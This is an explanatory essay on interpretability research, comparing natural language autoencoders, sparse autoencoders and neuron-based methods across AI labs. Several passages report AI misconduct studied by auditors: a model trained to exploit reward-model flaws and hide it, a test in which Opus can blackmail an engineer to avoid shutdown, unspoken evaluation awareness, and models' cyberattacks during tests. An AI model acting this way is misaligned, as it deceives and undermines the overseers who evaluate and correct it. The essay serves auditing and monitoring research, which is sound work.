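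They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a steering direction. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference. About half the time, Opus then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In a second experiment, with a system prompt stating that even numbers would earn a reward, Opus usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Steering with an edit that changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction. The original preference for even numbers was fragile, and the team could not readily reproduce it through Anthropic's public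 interface.

The best evidence that NLAs can find something new comes from the Opus 4.6 audit. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if Opus were treating the user as a non-English speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

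### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if an automated grader found a reference to testing in any description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive coding in which Opus never voiced suspicion. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on the company's website.

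These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would still flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat about 4% as the noise level, since the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. They recommend using the measure only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

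Comparisons did come out as expected. Steering Opus towards evaluation awareness, using the directions from the audit, raised the measure on all six tests tried, and steering away lowered it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the measure stayed the same or fell, although several of the differences were too small to be sure of.

But the method missed obvious cases in one test, where Opus can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus sometimes writes that the scenario looks artificial, yet the NLA measure flagged fewer of these transcripts than a simple reading of the responses did. The descriptions did not mention a test even on tokens right beside the model's remark.

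### An audit with a known answer

Anthropic tested an automated auditor on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to be misaligned, so the correct answer was known. The model had been trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. One flaw was that reward models scored recipes higher if they included chocolate. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such flaws.

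Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. The SAEs had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

The comparison was somewhat unequal. The team trained both tools on general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained what that model had learned. An earlier Anthropic study had found that auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. Auditors would have the NLA's advantage in a real audit too, since they always have the model. An NLA trained at a later layer revealed many of the habits but not the underlying motive, so the choice of layer also matters. An auditor that could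 search the pretraining data found the invented documents almost at once without an NLA.

The NLA's most serious fault is that its descriptions can include invented claims. A description of a passage about a Korean dynasty might name a king who isn't in the passage. During training, reconstruction improved, but false claims about the text did not become less common and the writing got worse. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur on neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's thinking this way.

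### What the team kept from dictionary learning

SAEs went from being the main object of study to one way of checking a result. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the auditors rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active on the original question and outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

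The text-based methods need much of the same software, because they depend on recording activations from a running model and putting altered ones back. They remove the need to train a dictionary and label millions of features, but an NLA requires reinforcement learning on two whole language models. For Gemma 3 27B, this took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, after the initial finetuning.

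Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating five million tokens. An SAE or a linear probe needs only a small calculation per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered NLAs too compute-intensive to run on everything a model does in training, and thought the older tools might scale to that job.

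The team continued to publish research on features. In Anthropic's May 2026 updates, three researchers tried to predict which features will change a model's behaviour when used for steering, and the June updates include a Fellows project on a new type of SAE. By October, Anthropic was reporting improvements to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens uses one linear map per layer and no dictionary.

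### The December 2026 update

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is continuing some basic research on how models think and how training generalizes.

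Lindsey gives scientific and practical reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If developers can learn less from what a model writes, they have more need to examine its internals. Anthropic also had incidents to explain, including its models' cyberattacks on real systems during tests, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been representing when they acted.

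Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Given how much compute NLAs needed in May, the monitors presumably either use a method that needs much less or process only a sample of tokens.

Anthropic's change resembles the one Google DeepMind announced a year earlier, when it called on other researchers to join it. Some researchers still think full understanding is within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which came out before Lindsey's update, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of what made neurons confusing. The best-known early examples came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the architecture,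 with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. He says that most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters are also understandable. If he is right, Anthropic may have moved away from complete explanations because dictionaries were a poor way to find them, even though a better way already existed.

### Ten more engineers

Anthropic's demand for engineers did not fall when its aims changed. In an advertisement for interpretability research engineers, online in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck". It asked for at least 5 to 10 years of experience building software, required no research experience, and offered $315,000 to $560,000 a year. The work included bringing interpretability into safety audits "with real deadlines and high reliability expectations".

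The sample projects still included collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations. A newer one was a system for steering models at scale, similar to Golden Gate Claude but for safety research. In older advertisements, Anthropic asked both scientists and engineers to develop methods for understanding models. In the 2026 advertisement, it asks engineers to build software tools that meet researchers' needs. This is a clearer division of labour than the one used for the 2024 Sonnet paper.

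Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic* reports about ten openings for experienced machine learning infrastructure engineers. The team was also hiring scientists, but Anthropic posted a notice on 1 April saying there were no vacancies for research managers. The team's latest recorded headcount is 18, from May 2024. Ten engineers would have been more than half of that team, but it has probably grown a good deal since.

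### Could an engineering-heavy team change its aims?

Most of Anthropic's interpretability engineering was never specific to SAEs. For instance, the engineers maintain inference software that can record or change activations for almost any method. Four of the eight main contributors to the 2025 circuit-tracing papers (Ameisen, Batson, Lindsey and Pearce) also co-wrote the NLA paper, which has 20 authors. In it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thank at least 16 more people for help with infrastructure, including Tom Henighan, who had led the Sonnet project.

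The new ideas came largely from people on fellowships or from outside the team. Adam Karvonen led the oracle project as a MATS fellow, built its training infrastructure and did most of the experiments, while Anthropic staff ran the ones on Haiku. Fraser-Taliente was a fellow when he invented NLAs. Subhash Kantamneni, another lead author of the NLA paper, had earlier shown that SAE probes rarely beat simple ones. Two of the paper's other authors, Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing, came from OpenAI's interpretability work. Wu had managed the GPT-4 dictionary project, and a MATS profile still lists Mossing as leading OpenAI's team. With its engineers and computing resources, Anthropic was then able to use NLAs on its largest models in time for the Opus 4.6 audit.

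It is harder to tell whether the heavy investment in engineering slowed the change. Google DeepMind's much smaller team lowered the priority of SAE research 21 months before Lindsey's update, just after seeing SAEs lose to linear probes. Anthropic had less reason to stop then, because it published its most successful work with dictionaries, the circuit-tracing papers, in the same month. Several of the reasons that Lindsey gives, such as the cyber incidents and the decline in written reasoning, arose only later.

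## What the engineering made possible, compared across the three labs

In 2024 OpenAI built a working dictionary for GPT-4 at least as large as the one Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's paper had about a third as many authors. The table compares the main projects, using figures from the labs' own papers and announcements.

| Lab and date | Model studied | Authors | Dictionary size | Data or compute | Released |
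|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2023 | one-layer transformer | 24 | up to 131,072 features | 8 billion activations | pages for browsing features |
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | up to 34 million features | undisclosed | feature browser |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 9 | 16 million features | 40 billion tokens | training code, SAEs for GPT-2 small, feature viewer |
| Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | 10 | over 30 million features in total | about 20 PiB of activations; over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | all SAE weights, tutorial |
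| Anthropic, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 | up to 30 million features | about 16 billion tokens | code for the graph interface |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | all five sizes of Gemma 3 | 6 | over 1 trillion parameters in total | about 110 petabytes stored | all weights |

Templeton and colleagues withheld Sonnet's size for safety and competitive reasons. They also left the units off some of their graphs, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the project took.

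### Leads, engineers and everyone else

At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who made the main research decisions also wrote much of the code. Only Anthropic fits the common description of these teams as a few leads directing many engineers, and it fits only partly, because most of the people who built the tools for the Sonnet paper also studied features.

Even a small interpretability team at a lab depends on a large organization, and many of the people who help are not listed as authors. Templeton and colleagues thank the teams that trained Sonnet and ran the computing cluster, as well as Anthropic's security, communications and policy staff. Lieberum and colleagues thank 29 people by name, including one for engineering support.

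Many of Anthropic's extra authors worked on finding out what the features did. Eight people looked for safety-relevant features, and one they found activates on security flaws in code. When the team set it to five times its highest normal value, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security bug. Another feature made Sonnet lavish praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Two of OpenAI's four builders also looked for safety-relevant features, but alongside their other work.

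### Five people and one GPU

A much smaller group found interpretable features at about the same time as Anthropic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came out a few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity* and described SAEs for two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. None of its five authors was at the three labs. A training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one GPU. Anthropic used at least 160 times as many activations. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing resources, and OpenAI gave the group credits for its models.

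GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each feature, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict where the feature would activate. In early layers, these predictions were much more accurate for SAE features than for directions found by standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

The group also traced simple mechanisms. It started from a feature in the last layer that predicts a closing bracket, switched off each feature in the layer before, and noted which removals weakened the target most. Repeating this layer by layer gave a small tree of causes. Eighteen months later, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which do something similar for a whole prompt in a much larger model.

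These SAEs had serious flaws. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. On MLP layers, many features died. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to study. Anthropic's resampling kept dead features to about 4% of its main dictionary, so the larger team got further with MLP layers, though on a simpler model.

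Hoagy Cunningham then joined Anthropic. Before the Sonnet runs, he and Adly Templeton checked that dictionary learning would work on Sonnet's residual stream. His earlier group's method had also worked best on the residual stream. The basic idea and the first good evidence for it had needed neither a big team nor much compute.

### Recording a trillion-parameter model

Very large models make the engineering much harder, even when their weights are public. Goodfire collected its 3 billion activation vectors from Kimi K2 Thinking by modifying SGLang, an open-source server for running large models quickly. Goodfire's engineers made two decisions that saved them a lot of work.

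The first was to use the server only to process existing text. A server processes a prompt many tokens at a time, then generates a reply one token at a time, which is much slower. Goodfire prepared all the text in advance, including any model replies it wanted to study. This let the engineers leave out support for CUDA graphs, pre-recorded sequences of GPU commands that mainly speed up generation.

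The second was where to record. Kimi is too large for one GPU, so eight GPUs each hold a slice of the weights, and for much of the computation each has only part of a result. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after an MLP layer had added its output. By then the GPUs have combined their partial results, so the engineers didn't need code to collect them.

They still had to get the activations off the GPUs without making the model wait:

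1. The server copies each batch of activations to a spare area of GPU memory. This is fast because the data stays on the chip, and the model can carry on at once.
2. A separate process waits for the copy to finish and moves it to the main computer's memory.
3. Another process sorts the vectors by document, compresses them and writes them to disk.

Each eight-GPU machine handled 14,000 tokens per second. Goodfire estimates that a more naive method would have taken close to a week on the same ten machines instead of six hours, so the engineering made the job some 25 to 30 times faster. One machine could have finished in two and a half days, so a well-equipped university group could do the job.

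Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer Kimi's reasoning as the model generated it. This first pass covered a single layer, so it is closer to the Sonnet and GPT-4 projects than to Gemma Scope.

### What academics and volunteers built

Academics and volunteers have built similar tools for smaller open models. Early in 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 small. *Llama Scope*, mainly by researchers at Fudan University, followed later that year with SAEs for a model with 8 billion parameters. The circuit-tracing library by Hanna and colleagues works on somewhat larger models but relies on transcoders that others trained.

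Google DeepMind could train a fairly large SAE for a model of this size in about a day on eight chips that were already several years old, so an outside group can train its own SAE and study one layer in depth. Covering every layer at several sizes takes a lab's resources or someone else's release. At a day each, the more than 2,000 SAEs in Gemma Scope would have taken those chips over five years. Many were smaller than the one that took a day, but a few had eight times as many features.

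Some of the heaviest engineering is also optional. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the rest of their method still produces useful insights with single-layer transcoders or even ordinary neurons in place of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), so a group without the resources to train a CLT can still trace circuits.

### Which advantage mattered?

The labs had private models, a lot of compute, many engineers and a research direction that much of each team shared. Compute and engineering skill probably explain most of their dictionaries' scale. Access to private models explains the safety audits, and staff numbers mainly explain how thoroughly Anthropic studied its features. None of the comparisons behind these explanations isolates a single factor, because the groups differed in several ways at once.

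Goodfire's Kimi project is the best test of whether private access was necessary. Goodfire applied dictionary learning to an enormous model whose weights anyone could download. But it did so at least about a year and a half after the Sonnet paper and could build on the labs' published methods, so the project doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same in May 2024. Some of the Sonnet findings did need a capable chat model, though not necessarily a private one. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that seems to represent Sonnet's assistant character, and pushing it far below zero made Sonnet describe itself as a person. Open chat models also have an assistant character, though Pythia-70M doesn't. Some questions about a particular model do require private access. For example, Anthropic had to search its own training data to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly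 answered in Russian.

The best comparison of staff numbers is between OpenAI's four builders and Anthropic's larger group in 2024, since both had private models and a frontier lab's computers. But OpenAI could start from Anthropic's published methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that four people could have done the work first.

The effect of compute is easiest to see within one team. With more chips, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI could have trained their largest dictionary for longer and reached a lower error. But compute and engineering are partly interchangeable. OpenAI's systems improvements made its largest runs up to ten times as fast, and Goodfire's gain was larger. A lab with weaker engineers would have needed many more chips for the same result, so hardware's contribution to a dictionary's size can't meaningfully be separated from engineering's.

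Research direction is the hardest of the four to test by comparing labs, since all three were training SAEs in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues had chosen the same direction outside those labs. Changes within a lab are more informative. Google DeepMind kept most of the same people when it turned from SAEs to probes, and Google was soon using probes in Gemini. Better SAE engineering had not produced anything comparable, which suggests that the choice of method limited the lab's practical results more than the number of engineers did.

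Anthropic's circuit tracing also depended on a new idea, which was much easier to copy than to develop. The paper that introduced the method had 27 authors and the paper on the open-source version had four, so a project may need a large team only the first time.

### Was Sonnet just a bigger run?

Joel Burget wrote in *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* that the Sonnet paper mostly scaled up existing techniques, and Bloom replied that scale was basically the point. Bloom thought it unproductive to criticize the project for not proving interpretability useful if that was never its goal, and noted that other teams at Anthropic were working on harder problems.

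Bloom is right about the experiment's purpose, but a result like this is most valuable the first time. OpenAI reported interpretable features in GPT-4 a few weeks later, and researchers would have learned much less from a third huge dictionary for one layer of another model.

Some of Burget's other points are harder to answer with scale. Burget thought the features shown in the paper looked trustworthy only above roughly 30 to 40% of their maximum strength, and only a small fraction of activations were that strong. Bloom replied that the SAE might not be at fault, because the model's own representations could be messy. Google DeepMind's team later found that weak activations often seemed meaningless in its SAEs too, which supports Burget's worry but doesn't show whether the SAE or the model is the cause.

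Burget also wanted to know what a model believes about the person it is talking to, the way one colleague knows another's background and current mood. A list of 300 active features, including one for honesty, falls far short of that. A larger dictionary would make the list more precise, but someone would still have to work out how the features combine.

Covering a whole model would also be expensive. Burget pointed out that if Sonnet had 100 layers, somebody would have to repeat the training and analysis for each one. Bloom compared this to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive and ambitious for individual groups, and suggested that researchers pool their efforts. Two months later, Google DeepMind did part of this by paying for Gemma Scope and letting everyone use it.

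### Coding agents and the demand for engineers

Much of the work on these projects is ordinary programming, such as moving data between buffers, splitting batches and fixing failed tests. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, can do some of it, but they do not appear to be simply replacing engineers. Anthropic was still hiring engineers for its interpretability team in April 2026, and Goodfire was growing quickly and wanted people for both research and infrastructure.

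This is good evidence that agents had not removed the need for research engineers by spring 2026, but weak evidence about whether they had reduced it, because the number of openings can't be compared with how many there would have been without agents. If agents halved the engineering in each project but the team took on three times as many projects, it would still hire. Anthropic's new engineers were also meant to do work that hardly existed in 2024, such as supporting safety audits.

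The effect probably also depends on the task. At Goodfire, an agent could plausibly have written much of the code that copies and labels activations. But choosing to skip CUDA graphs and to record at one particular point required someone who understood both the server and what an SAE needs, and those choices determined how much code there was to write. Agents may learn to make such choices too, but for now a team that uses them still needs people who can tell whether a choice was right, because a mislabelled activation can spoil a dictionary without causing an error message.

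A better test would compare similar projects from before and after agents became common. The two Gemma Scope releases don't provide one, because the second reused training code from the first, and that reuse alone could explain its shorter author list.

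## What the concentration on dictionary learning cost in exploratory breadth

Critics of the field's enthusiasm for SAEs tend to treat three claims as one: each lab's team narrowed its research, other researchers followed, and better methods went unexplored as a result. A team's publication list is enough to check whether its research narrowed. Showing that others followed requires counting SAE papers as a share of all interpretability papers, then finding some evidence that the labs caused any rise. The claim about better methods needs the most evidence, because it requires showing that another method works better, that researchers could have made it work at the time, and that they neglected it because of SAEs.

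### What each team published

Anthropic publishes most of its interpretability research, including its informal monthly updates, on one website. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, gives a one-line description of each post up to July 2026. The table sorts the posts from 2023 onwards, plus the October 2026 update, by whether they mainly concern dictionary learning. Each mixed or unclear post counts as half in the estimated share.

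| Year | Posts | Mainly dictionary learning | Mixed or unclear | Mainly something else | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 29% |
| 2024 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 65% |
| 2025 | 19 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 2026 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 29% |

The estimate for the whole period is 55%, but it depends heavily on how the mixed posts are counted. Leaving them out would give 37%, and counting them in full would give 74%. Counting each as half seems about right for the monthly updates. In April 2024, four of Anthropic's seven research notes were about dictionary learning. The other three covered model architecture, a way to isolate paths of different lengths through a model, and the history of physics. The count also gives a short note the same weight as a circuit-tracing paper, which understates dictionary learning in 2025.

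In early 2023 the team wrote about how small networks memorize their training data and why some coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from others. In 2024 only one post, an essay on qualitative research, was clearly unrelated to dictionary learning. By 2026 the longer papers were about emotion concepts, describing activations in ordinary language, and a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with, while two short updates covered dictionary learning.

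OpenAI's team published much less. Of its six main publications from 2023 to 2025, four used SAEs: one trained a dictionary on GPT-4, and three applied smaller dictionaries. The other two were the 2023 project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons and the 2025 paper on sparse-weight transformers, which took a very different approach.

Google DeepMind's team spent part of 2023 studying how models recall facts. In the spring and summer of 2024, nearly all its main publications were about SAEs. In 2025 it split its effort between SAEs and other topics, such as Gemini's odd behaviour around shutdown. Its 2026 publications include work on probes and finetuning.

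All three teams narrowed their research, but not for long. Anthropic did so the longest, for two years, and even then it kept separate groups working on attention and circuits.

### Whether the field followed

In early 2025, a self-described outsider commented in passing on a forum that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability, so the figure is only an impression. In an invited workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) more cautiously called them "a big focus" of recent work.

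*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the literature up to October 2026, includes 138 studies, mostly from 2024 onwards, which is a lot for one method. The survey searched for SAEs and closely related subjects, so it can't show what share of the field SAE papers made up.

Workshop programmes at least cover both kinds of work. NEMI (2025), an interpretability workshop in Boston, listed its posters in random order, so the first few are a random but very small sample. None of the first six titles mentions SAEs. If half of the posters had been about SAEs, the chance of finding none in the first six would be 1 in 64. If a third had been, the chance would be about 9%, so a third is still quite possible. Researchers also use SAEs without mentioning them in the title.

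Researchers had many other ideas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) collected the views of 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits. It gives dictionary learning about four pages, more than any other way of splitting up a network. It also covers probes, models designed to be easier to interpret, tests of whether an explanation is right, and automated research.

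Even a good count would not show who followed whom. In April 2024 Anthropic's 17 people held about a third of the field's full-time positions, by the team's own estimate. In a field that small, one lab can change the overall balance of research by changing its own direction, even if nobody else changes course. People outside the three labs had also tried SAEs before Anthropic published anything on them, so outsiders weren't simply following a trend.

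The field has grown a great deal since. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop in their series. They designed the next one around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, a debate that the disappointing SAE results did much to start.

### Going back to neurons

The most direct evidence of a missed option concerns neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

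They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have undone.

Those sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, which measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high in the largest because it has so many more neurons. A full explanation of one prediction therefore still gets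 longer as models grow.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" in response to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, and an automated description of those activations doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less.

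Neurons were also fairly useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had shown a similar limitation when Google DeepMind compared them with probes.

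Researchers could not easily have done this in 2023. In blind ratings that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and Cammarata recalls that the OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts. Tigges and colleagues relied on research agents, and Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with a lens that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

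Still, some of those tools might have arrived sooner if more people had kept working on neurons. For example, looking at what a neuron writes doesn't require a 2026 model. This is the strongest evidence so far of a missed opportunity, but it is very new, and nobody has shown that neurons beat well-trained SAEs across a broad range of tasks.

### Decomposing the weights

An SAE splits up activations, so what it finds depends partly on the text that went through the model. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights, which are what the model computes with. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). In a later version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

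$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. A small network estimates each piece's importance on the input $\mathbf{x}$ as a number $g_c(\mathbf{x})$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with an importance of 0.2 can run at anywhere from 20% to 100% of its full strength. Training rewards the decomposition when the model's output stays the same, and a penalty pushes the importances down. If the output stays the same under all this random scaling, the model probably didn't need the unimportant pieces on that input.

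Most of the early tests of parameter decomposition used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs extended the method to GPT-2 small and found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball. SAEs had reached language models of about that size two years earlier. Parameter decomposition could still prove better because it deals with the model's mechanism directly, but these results don't show that it is. Far fewer people have worked on it than on SAEs, so its slow progress isn't strong evidence against it.

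Anthropic had thought about a related weakness early on. In April 2024 Anthropic researchers pointed out that ordinary dictionary learning looks only at activations and ignores both gradients and weights. They suggested that a feature should be sparse in two ways, active on few tokens and influential on few outputs. One of the terms they proposed adding to an SAE's loss was

$$\alpha \sum_i \left| f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{model}}}{\partial f_i} \right|$$

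which charges each feature for its estimated effect on the language model's own loss, $L_{\text{model}}$. They thought this might make dictionary learning much more efficient. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the new features looked about as good as the usual ones, which the researchers didn't consider decisive. They planned to come back to it, perhaps not for a few months, and invited others to try it in the meantime.

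The later titles and descriptions that RSS Parrot lists don't mention the idea. They do mention an investigation of TopK and gated SAEs in June 2024, optimization techniques in January 2025 and dictionary initialization in October 2025. Someone may have tried the idea again without success, but it appears from the public record that the team kept refining the existing method and did not pursue a more unusual variant.

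### Comparing two models

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model when its developers trained it further. This is easier than working out how the whole model works, since most of the model stays the same, and the changes are often what a safety team cares about.

In late 2024, Anthropic began publishing on model diffing, using dictionaries to compare a model with a changed version of it. In one method, researchers train a dictionary on the original model, continue training it on the changed model, and look for the features whose directions moved most. In another, they train a single crosscoder on both models. Each feature then has one decoder direction per model, and if the direction for the original model is close to zero, the feature seems to be new in the changed model.

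That second test can mislead. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that the L1 penalty could make features look unique to a chat model when the original model had them too. A variant of TopK largely fixed this. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, probably the best-known success of model diffing, also came from comparing a model before and after training.

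Simpler versions worked as well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran unrelated text through a model before and after finetuning on a narrow subject, and took the difference between the activations on the first few tokens. Steering with this difference made the model write text that resembled the finetuning data. Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, seem only to hide it.

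SAEs probably didn't crowd out model diffing, since some of the first tools for it were dictionaries. They may have delayed the simple version, which is to subtract one model's activations from another's. That was already possible in 2023, although auditors had fewer interesting finetuned models to try it on.

### What could narrow a team

Several things could keep a team on one method after it stops being the best choice, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

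Infrastructure built for one kind of experiment makes the next experiment of that kind easier to run. Gemma Scope 2 is fairly good evidence that it also prolongs old work, since Google DeepMind's team reused its training code to build the release after lowering the priority of SAE research. But some infrastructure, such as software for recording and altering activations, is useful for almost any method.

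A measurable loss is also tempting, because it lets a team make steady small improvements. Anthropic's preference for changes that cut the loss by at least 1% is the clearest example. The usual score for an SAE also made the results look better than they were, as OpenAI's team had pointed out. It is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

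where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the language model's loss with the activations set to zero. If the model's normal loss is 2.0, zeroing raises it to 12.0, and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.2, the score is 98%. That sounds nearly perfect. But models need more and more compute for each further cut in loss, so the missing 0.2 might represent most of the compute that went into the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people outside interpretability didn't realize this. Leo Gao basically agreed, while Nanda said that the conversion to compute was hard to do well and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an SAE.

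There is little evidence that the labs narrowed their teams by hiring people for their skill with one method. Anthropic recruited from many fields, and several people who built or studied its dictionaries later worked on other methods. But outsiders can't see whether the labs turned away applicants with different ideas.

Free tools probably steered outside researchers toward dictionary learning, such as those who used Gemma Scope because it saved them from training their own SAEs. But nobody knows what these researchers would have studied otherwise. Some of them used the dictionaries to find fault with SAEs, so a release can influence what people study without convincing them that the method works.

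### Do large teams explore less?

A much larger body of evidence comes from the study of science itself. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in *Nature* in 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether each one displaced earlier work or built on it:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

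For a paper, $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, then $D$ = 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper opened a new line of work, since later papers cite it without citing its references, while a negative score suggests that it developed an existing line.

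As teams grew from 1 to 50 members, the typical score fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Differences between the people in large and small teams did not explain most of the decline.

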